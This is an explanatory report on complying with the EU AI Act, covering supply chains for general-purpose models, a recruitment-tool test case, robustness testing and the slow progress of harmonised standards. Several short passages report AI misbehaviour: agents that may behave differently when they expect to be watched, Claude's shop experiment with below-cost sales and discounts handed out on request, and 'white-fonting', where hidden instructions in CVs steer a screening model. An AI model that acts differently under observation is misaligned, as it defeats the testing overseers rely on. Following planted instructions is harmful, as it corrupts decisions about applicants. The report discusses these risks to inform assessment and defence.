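The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can integrate it into their products. Suppose a software company pays for access to such a model and sells a recruitment tool that uses it. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the whole tool, including the model, meets the Act's requirements. If it alters the model enough, it may also become the provider of the altered model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, its duties as the model's provider cover only the alteration. For example, it would have to document the new data it used.

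The company needs information that only the model supplier has, such as where the training data came from and which tasks the model handles badly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how little of this the Act guarantees. Suppliers must give business customers a high-level account of the model, its development and its data. The detailed specification, including the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, goes only to the national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. An authority can therefore know more about the model than the company that has to prove the tool works. A voluntary Code of Practice gives suppliers a standard form for the information but largely keeps the same division.

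Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks. Gardhouse and colleagues list the four that the Code of Practice specifies: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. These evaluations don't show a recruitment company whether the model overlooks forklift licences.

Legislators tried to close the gap with Article 25(4). In the version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the supplier and the system provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to "fully comply". Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the article requires a company that downloads a free model to have a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. A commercial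 supplier with thousands of customers, meanwhile, has little reason to negotiate with a small one. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, but it had not published any when the recruitment paper appeared.

### Keeping high-risk uses out of the purpose

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider that sells an assistant for all kinds of office work has to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials, or those uses become part of the intended purpose. "Do not use this assistant to filter, score or rank job applicants" is clear, but a personnel manager who reads "Not for high-risk uses" has to guess which uses are excluded.

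A disclaimer in the terms of service is therefore not enough if the provider advertises the system for recruitment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public bodies. Those providers would have to change their advertising or accept the high-risk duties.

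The draft doesn't require a provider to block the excluded uses technically. But the European Commission would apply its rule in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". For a language model, that includes almost any high-risk task that consists of reading and writing. A provider would strengthen its case by making the assistant decline to rank applicants, even though some users will get round the refusal by rephrasing.

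If the exclusion holds, an employer who uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider clearly ruled out that change, so it owes the employer no documentation or test access under Article 25(2). A small firm with a chatbot subscription would then have to produce technical documentation and test reports for a product it can't inspect. Many such firms probably won't realise this, so even a legally sound exclusion can leave applicants facing a tool that nobody has tested for that purpose.

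The draft's recruitment examples show that the line runs between tasks. One language model could do everything in this table, given different instructions.

| What the software does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Converts applications to another file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories | May be exempt as a preparatory task |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
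| Decides for itself which qualifications the job requires | High-risk |
| Scores or ranks applicants, even if a recruiter can override the result | High-risk |

The draft's rule against splitting a product into harmless-looking modules also covers agents. For example, one component might search professional networks for candidates, another summarise their profiles, and a third recommend whom to invite. The European Commission would assess them as one system if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, even if one component alone would qualify for an exemption. A component stays outside that system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence the decision. A calendar tool that books interviews with people the recruiter has already chosen would probably meet both conditions.

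### A recruitment tool as a test case

For the recruitment paper, researchers from three universities in Pisa worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank. They first agreed on terms and a scenario, a recruitment tool that uses another company's language model without further training. The tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The team then turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items with 488 guiding questions, and looked for evidence that a provider of such a tool would struggle to obtain.

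Several of the questions on Article 15 are hard to answer because of the bought-in model:

- If no recognised benchmark exists, how does the provider justify the one it chose?
- Which contractual safeguards keep the model's accuracy appropriate for recruitment?
- Which faults in the supplier's system could cause faults in the tool, and how does the provider detect them during use?
- How does the provider authenticate and record updates to the model?

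The provider can collect evidence for some of these without examining the model's internals. In an ablation test, for instance, it removes one item from a CV, such as the name of the university, and checks whether the score changes. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, the provider can also analyse which features influenced the score. With a closed model, it must rely on such tests and on what the supplier discloses.

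Explanations are a particular weakness. If a recruiter asks the tool why an applicant scored 62, the model will produce a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what determined the score. The toolkit includes a question for providers about how they deal with this. Evidence that recruiters find the explanations reasonable wouldn't show that the explanations are accurate.

The toolkit helps a company find out what it doesn't know, but it doesn't define which answers are good enough. When a question is about which numerical threshold is appropriate, the provider still has to supply and defend the number. The researchers have not yet tested the toolkit with users, and no job applicants took part in designing it.

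### The same applicant in different words

The tool should treat two applications alike if they describe the same person in different words. Language models score lower on exam questions that have been paraphrased, which is a reason to doubt that it will. Those results don't show how large the effect would be in recruitment, because job applications, unlike exam questions, have no right answer. The provider has to measure the effect on its own tool.

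Suppose the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone with at least 80. The company has people reword each application several times without changing the facts, and finds that an applicant's scores vary with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. If m is the applicant's average score and the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that a given wording falls below the cut-off is

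Φ((80 − m) / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For an applicant who averages 90, the probability is about 0.04%. For one who averages 82, it is 25%.

The company should report stability near the cut-off separately, because an overall figure can hide how often wording changes decisions there. Suppose 30 of 200 applicants have average scores 2 points above or below the cut-off and the rest are far from it. Wording would put about 7 or 8 of those 30, or one in four, on the wrong side. The company could still truthfully declare that 96% of all decisions don't depend on wording.

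Recruiters also need to know which score differences are meaningful. With a standard deviation of 3, two applicants' scores have to differ by about 8 points (1.96 × 3 × √2) before wording is unlikely to explain the gap. A ranking that puts 85 above 81 therefore suggests more precision than the tool has. One of the toolkit's questions is how the provider informs recruiters when the difference between two scores isn't statistically significant.

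The company could average the scores of nine rewordings, which would cut the standard deviation to 1 point if the variations are independent. The applicant who averages 82 would then fall below the cut-off about 2% of the time. Averaging takes nine times as much computing, and it can't remove a consistent bias. If the model scores polished prose higher and every rewording keeps the applicant's plain style, the average will be stable but still unfair.

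The order of applicants matters if the tool compares several in one request. To test for this effect, the company can take 100 groups of ten applicants and run each group ten times, moving everyone along one place each time so that each applicant occupies every position once. If order has no effect, the applicant listed first should win about 100 of the 1,000 runs, so 160 wins would be a clear warning. Scoring each applicant in a separate request avoids the problem.

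Layout can cause errors before the model scores a CV. Software that extracts text from a two-column CV may read straight across both columns and attach the dates of one job to another. The company should therefore save the same CV in several layouts and compare the extracted text as well as the scores, to find out which stage caused an error. The toolkit also mentions "white-fonting", in which an applicant adds keywords or instructions in white text on a white page so that the software reads them but a recruiter doesn't see them.

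### Other obstacles to testing

The tool's outputs may be as open-ended as its inputs. A label is easy to check, but if the tool also writes a paragraph about each applicant, a tester has to check every statement in it. The tool may give an applicant a reasonable score but write that they hold a licence that isn't in the CV.

Recruiters disagree about the correct answer even when it is a simple yes or no. Suppose two recruiters agree on 80% of applicants, and each independently matches the profession's majority view with the same probability q. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, so q is about 89%. Software that always matched the majority view would score only about 89% against one recruiter's decisions, while software that had copied that recruiter's prejudices could score higher. The company should have several recruiters judge each test application, and should declare how often they agreed.

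A model supplier can also change the model after the tests. If the recruitment tool sends its requests to the supplier's computers, an update may alter the scores without any change to the company's own software. The company can keep 500 applications with recorded results and rerun them every night. If none of the 500 shortlist decisions changes, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 0.6% of decisions on similar applications would change. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, so the company first has to measure how much the results vary without an update.

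It is unclear whether such an update counts as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. The company didn't make the change and may not know what it was. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. In the meantime, the company can't describe the updates in advance, but its original assessment could describe the test that any new version has to pass.

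### Agents that choose their own steps

An ordinary recruitment tool follows steps set by its developers, whereas an agent selects each step as it runs. If it can use any of six tools at each of ten steps, there are about 60 million possible sequences. Most would never occur, but the provider can't easily predict which ones will.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to employees' tastes, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent in charge, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

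Those experiments took place in 2025 and newer models are far more capable, so the losses are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The difference between the two offices is more useful, because it shows that success with one group of customers was weak evidence about another, even though the task was the same. Gardhouse and colleagues call this uneven competence "jaggedness", which makes it risky to infer an agent's performance on one task from its performance on a similar one.

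They also cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect to be watched and behave differently otherwise. This undermines the assumption that a test is a sample of normal use. An agent that recognises a test might pass it and still cause harm at work, a problem that doesn't arise with the melanoma classifier because it can't tell when it is being assessed. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and check random samples of real work, but neither measure guarantees that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work.

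The organisation that uses an agent, called the deployer, often decides which tools, files and permissions the agent gets. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act demands too little of deployers, and they identify keeping logs and monitoring as the only relevant duties. That understates the Act somewhat, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions list the permitted tools, an employer that connects the agent to an unlisted one, such as its payroll system, breaches Article 26. But the provider can list only tools it has considered, and an instruction to use "appropriate tools" would have little effect.

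### Are the available remedies enough?

The simplest remedy is to narrow the task. The software company could sell its tool only for warehouse jobs in Italy, accept applications only in Italian and on a fixed form, and let the tool return only "invite", "review" or "not qualified". With the task this narrow, the company could draw a representative sample of applications and measure the tool's sensitivity for qualified applicants. The model's other abilities would no longer matter much, because users couldn't reach them through the product. If a hidden instruction in an application changed the model's output, the worst result would be a wrong label.

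Critics can object that this doesn't solve the problem, because an applicant's description of past jobs is still free text and the model may react to any feature of it. A form strict enough to prevent that might leave so little to interpret that an ordinary program could do the work. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the melanoma classifier, which can react to any feature of a photograph. The Act requires an appropriate level of performance for the declared purpose, which a provider can measure on a good sample, and doesn't require the provider to understand every reaction of its model.

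Fixing the model version prevents silent updates. The company can require a dated version in its contract or run an open model on its own computers. According to the recruitment paper, companies tend to choose closed models partly because benchmark studies found them better, but ranking warehouse applications may not need the best model. A fixed version keeps its known weaknesses, and the supplier may withdraw it, so the contract should guarantee enough notice for the company to test the replacement before switching.

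Test evidence from the supplier is also useful because the supplier may know of failures that appear only once in a million requests, which a company with 500 test applications would almost certainly miss. But a supplier's results on general tasks don't establish how well the tool ranks warehouse applicants, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that suppliers can't foresee every risk of a particular combination of model, tools and setting. The company should ask the supplier to disclose known failures, give notice of changes and provide access for testing, and should measure performance on the task itself.

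A provider can declare a broader product as a set of uses, each with its own limits and test results. This fits the draft guidelines, under which providers should describe the different contexts of use. But the number of test cases grows quickly. If each use needs 138 cases in each language, as each group did in the melanoma test, 40 uses in the EU's 24 official languages require about 132,000 cases, each with a reliable reference answer. The provider can reuse the cases when the model changes, as long as nobody has trained or adjusted the new version on them. Users may also combine two tested uses, such as summarizing each application and then ranking the summaries. If a summary omits a qualification, the ranking can be wrong even though the ranking function passed its test.

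Together, these remedies are probably enough for the provider of a narrow tool with a fixed version to declare a boundary that an assessor can check. They are not enough for an agent that finds its own tools and is offered for "all personnel work", because no feasible set of tests represents such a broad purpose. The agent's provider would have to exclude the high-risk parts of that work or list the ones it has tested.

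An agent also needs limits on its actions. The company could let a recruitment agent read applications and propose a shortlist, but require a recruiter's approval before it contacts or rejects anyone. Engineers can enforce that rule with ordinary software outside the model and verify it by conventional methods. The approval adds little protection if the recruiter approves 200 proposals in ten minutes, and the company would still have to test the shortlist's quality.

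## Who checks the declaration, and against which standards?

The company selling the recruitment tool will assess its own declaration before sale, while the maker of the melanoma classifier needs an outside body to approve its declaration. Neither company has a harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness to follow, and work on those standards is still at an early stage.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

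Annex III of the AI Act lists eight high-risk areas of use. In seven of them, including recruitment, credit and education, providers assess their own systems under Article 43. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. The procedure doesn't require an outside body to review the documentation before sale or anyone to repeat the tests.

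The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A provider in this area can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. Until standards or specifications exist for accuracy and robustness, these providers can't choose internal control, which is cheaper.

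The melanoma classifier goes through the outside assessment that medical-device law prescribes. Annex VII of the AI Act sets out a notified body's powers, and Article 43(3), as adopted in 2024, extends the main ones to assessments of products such as medical devices. The notified body examines the technical documentation. The provider must also give it full access to the training, validation and testing data if its task requires that access. The notified body can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons.

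A notified body doesn't have to repeat the provider's tests routinely. It may demand further evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Rerunning the software on the company's stored photographs takes little effort and would reveal a miscalculated sensitivity, but the notified body would need fresh cases to discover that the photographs are unlike those from other clinics.

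Suppose the notified body photographs new lesions, runs the classifier on the images, and fails it if it flags less than the promised 85% of melanomas. The table shows how often chance alone would produce the wrong verdict.

| Melanomas in the new test | True sensitivity is 90%, but the software fails | True sensitivity is 80%, but the software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 19% |
| 200 | 1% | 4% |

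If the test used 50 melanomas, almost one bad product in five would pass. With 200 the test works well, but a clinic that sees 20 melanomas a quarter would take two and a half years to supply them. Notified bodies will therefore probably rely mostly on the provider's data. They can still check things that don't require new patients, such as whether the provider set its pass mark before it saw the results.

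Market surveillance authorities can examine a self-assessed system after it is sold. Under Article 74, they can obtain its documentation and data sets as far as their task requires. But a recruitment company may have used the system to rank applicants for years before an authority examines it.

### What the Commission asked for

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing most of the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for the standards, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

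The passage on accuracy is the most detailed of the three. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standards must also supply metrics and tools for particular kinds of system. The European Commission warns against confusing this sense of accuracy with statistical accuracy.

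On robustness, the request requires only that the standards cover everything in Article 15(4). On cybersecurity, they must cover everything in Article 15(5) and take account of the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards on all ten subjects must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily research that is still experimental. A standard is therefore unlikely to require the melanoma company to use the newest methods for proving robustness.

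Each harmonised standard must contain an annex, called Annex Z, that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists relevant requirements they leave out. A provider gains the presumption of conformity only for the requirements covered. If a standard covered blurred photographs but not lighting, for example, the company would have to justify its lighting tests without the presumption.

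### Where the standards stand

The June 2025 request gave the standards bodies only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, although they had been working under an earlier request since 2023. They missed the deadline. The table gives the main standard for each subject and its latest status, as listed by standards bodies and catalogues by early December 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft or planned European standard.

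| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to public enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German edition of the draft dated September 2026 |
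| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project, 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project, 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent to public enquiry, 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Anyone can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, through a national standards body. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. The draft standard on logging reached enquiry more than 15 months after its due date, according to its catalogue entry (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

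The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The article describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI. A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. The melanoma company can now follow EN 18286 to meet Article 17, for instance by recording who approves each release. But software released under excellent procedures can still miss half of all melanomas.

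A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't provide the same presumption. The European Commission concluded that "risk" means fundamentally different things in this standard and in the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people affected by it. For example, a missed melanoma might count under such a standard mainly as a threat to the clinic's reputation.

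In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. They had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the enquiry result was positive. These measures may have helped with quality management, but they did not produce a standard on accuracy or robustness in time.

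### Why accuracy and robustness fell behind

The standards bodies have reorganised the work on accuracy and robustness several times. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an early call for experts, describes a single framework for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By May 2025 accuracy and robustness had become Part 2 of a series, according to the original project entry from the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In March 2026 Serbia's standards institute registered a Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*).

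By July 2026, Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework had changed to cover transparency, and Part 3 covered only human oversight. The list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published on Portail Qualité by Luxembourg's standards body, included no part on accuracy or robustness. Those topics returned on 4 August as Parts 4 and 5, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for accuracy and robustness. Neither entry lists a draft.

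The renumbering can mislead buyers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027) still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract below it is about transparency. A provider that orders this draft for its title will probably receive a document on a different subject.

DIN's entries give no reason for the split. The most likely explanation is that it let drafts on transparency and human oversight go to enquiry without waiting for the harder subjects. The separate parts also match the European Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as two subjects. In a February 2025 review of all the drafts, the Commission found problems with their structure, their scope, how they fitted together, and the level of detail in their technical requirements.

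The new parts may arrive too late for many providers. EN 18286 took about a year from public enquiry to citation. At that speed, a draft on accuracy would have to go to enquiry this month to be ready for recruitment software in December 2027. To be ready for the melanoma classifier, it would have to go to enquiry by August 2027. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, as it did with the 2023 request.

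### What providers can use in the meantime

Article 41 allows the European Commission to fill gaps in the harmonised standards with common specifications. Following these creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to cover the delay in the standards. Guidance would help providers choose their tests but wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

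For now, the melanoma company has to show compliance with Article 15 directly. It could prepare its own version of an Annex Z, listing each duty in the article beside the test that supports it and the reason for the pass mark. It can take methods from ISO documents and draft standards, but a draft may change, and even a published standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

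The cybersecurity draft is a useful guide because much of its structure is public. For each of the five types of weakness in Article 15(5), it has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. Its testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red teaming, and has a clause on what testers assume the attacker knows.

The introduction to the draft standard *prEN 18282*, reproduced by iTeh Standards, states that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft leaves ordinary IT security, such as protecting passwords, to other standards. It says it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than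 a page long, which is too short to set a pass mark for every kind of system. A provider will probably have to set some of its own.

### Should one standard cover every sector?

The abstract of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes accuracy requirements that are "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues want to add sector-specific layers and a shared repository of methods. They found ISO's report on neural networks too generic, and a general standard could have the same weakness.

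The JRC brief argues for general standards because it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to list robustness techniques that suit all of them. The main standards should instead set criteria that providers must follow when they choose metrics, thresholds and test conditions, and should specify the evidence needed to justify those choices. Standards for particular sectors or technologies can then add detail where necessary.

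A general standard also covers new kinds of products. If the melanoma company invented a scanner for a disease that no AI system yet detects, it could apply a general standard at once instead of waiting years for a dedicated one. A company that sells in several sectors would have only one basic procedure to learn. According to the Commission's request, technology-neutral standards also help firms compete on equal terms.

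Such a standard could prevent many of the worst declarations by requiring the company to name the population behind each figure, set its disturbances and tolerances before testing, and report confidence intervals. A declaration such as "High sensitivity in normal clinical practice; results may vary" would then fail for any product.

The weakness is that two companies can follow the procedure and reach different answers. One might let its classifier lose 3 points of sensitivity under warm lamps while a competitor allows 15, even though both tested what they declared and wrote a justification. A notified body could reject the 15 points as too lenient, but it would have no figure in the standard to cite, and another notified body might accept them.

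This also creates a difficulty for the European Commission, which will assess the standards before citing them. It plans to use a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A clause that told providers to "choose a suitable tolerance" would meet neither criterion. A better clause could specify how to set the tolerance. The provider would estimate the harm from each additional missed melanoma, state the largest acceptable number, and calculate the permitted loss from that. Companies could still judge the harm differently, but an assessor could see where they disagreed.

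The JRC also accepts additional layers, and the Commission's request permits them, so the two positions are closer than they look. The practical issue is which sectors justify the effort. As with minimum accuracy levels, skin cancer detection is a better candidate than recruitment because its correct answers are clearer. A dermatology layer could specify the lamps, the bands of skin tone and the minimum number of melanomas in each band. A recruitment layer could at least specify how to test a system on reworded versions of the same application.

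A repository of methods would be easier to agree on than thresholds. If it contained a protocol for photographing lesions under different lamps, ten companies could use that protocol instead of each inventing their own. Developers could tune their software to a published test, so the repository could publish the procedure but keep some of the test images secret.

### Benchmarks and repeatable checks

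Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which could supply some of the missing detail, but it sets no deadline for them. The nearest equivalents in the standards programme are two projects on evaluation methods for computer vision (prEN 18281) and language processing (ISO/IEC 23282). Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. The JRC expects such documents to provide specific requirements and guidance for some applications. Because they are organised by technology, they could help the melanoma company calculate its metrics consistently, but are less likely to settle which lamps or patients it should test.

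Researchers have also worked on making assessments more consistent. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, from December 2025, connects legal duties with test methods. This can lead two assessors to the same kind of test, but they may still apply different amounts of blur. The October 2026 review by Owotogbe and colleagues calls for specific elements in the claim itself. An assessor who receives a claim with all of them can at least attempt the same test as the company.

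How closely the results should match depends on what the assessor repeats. If the company hands over its photographs, its blurring program and version 2.1 of the software, a second laboratory should get the same 180 flagged melanomas. Any difference would need an explanation. If the laboratory collects 200 fresh melanomas instead, chance alone will move the result. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the standard error of the difference between two such tests is

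√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, so two honest tests can easily differ by almost 6 points. A standard on robustness should therefore state how large a difference counts as a failed repetition. Without such a rule, a company could dismiss a bad second result as chance, or a competitor could present an ordinary fluctuation as fraud.

### Who can see how the standards are written?

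The people who write these standards may decide how much performance a system can lose and still comply, and the public can't follow most of their discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

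CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part and whom those people work for. The European Commission replied that it didn't hold lists of the experts' employers. It argued that harmonised standards become part of EU law only once it cites them, so the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in favour of public access doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It added that disclosing these would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

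In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and gave it a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

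The Commission decided against applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a good reason to let the companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding which experts work for them, since requiring experts to name their employers would exclude nobody.

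The Commission also cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't easily check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses have representatives on the committee, some in leading roles and with EU funding.

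The faster procedure of October 2025 weakens the Commission's other reassurance, that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC will address the comments only in the next version. Suppose a future draft allowed melanoma-detection software to lose 5 points of sensitivity under warm lamps, and a patients' group objected. The draft could become a standard with that allowance unchanged, and the group might never learn who had proposed it.
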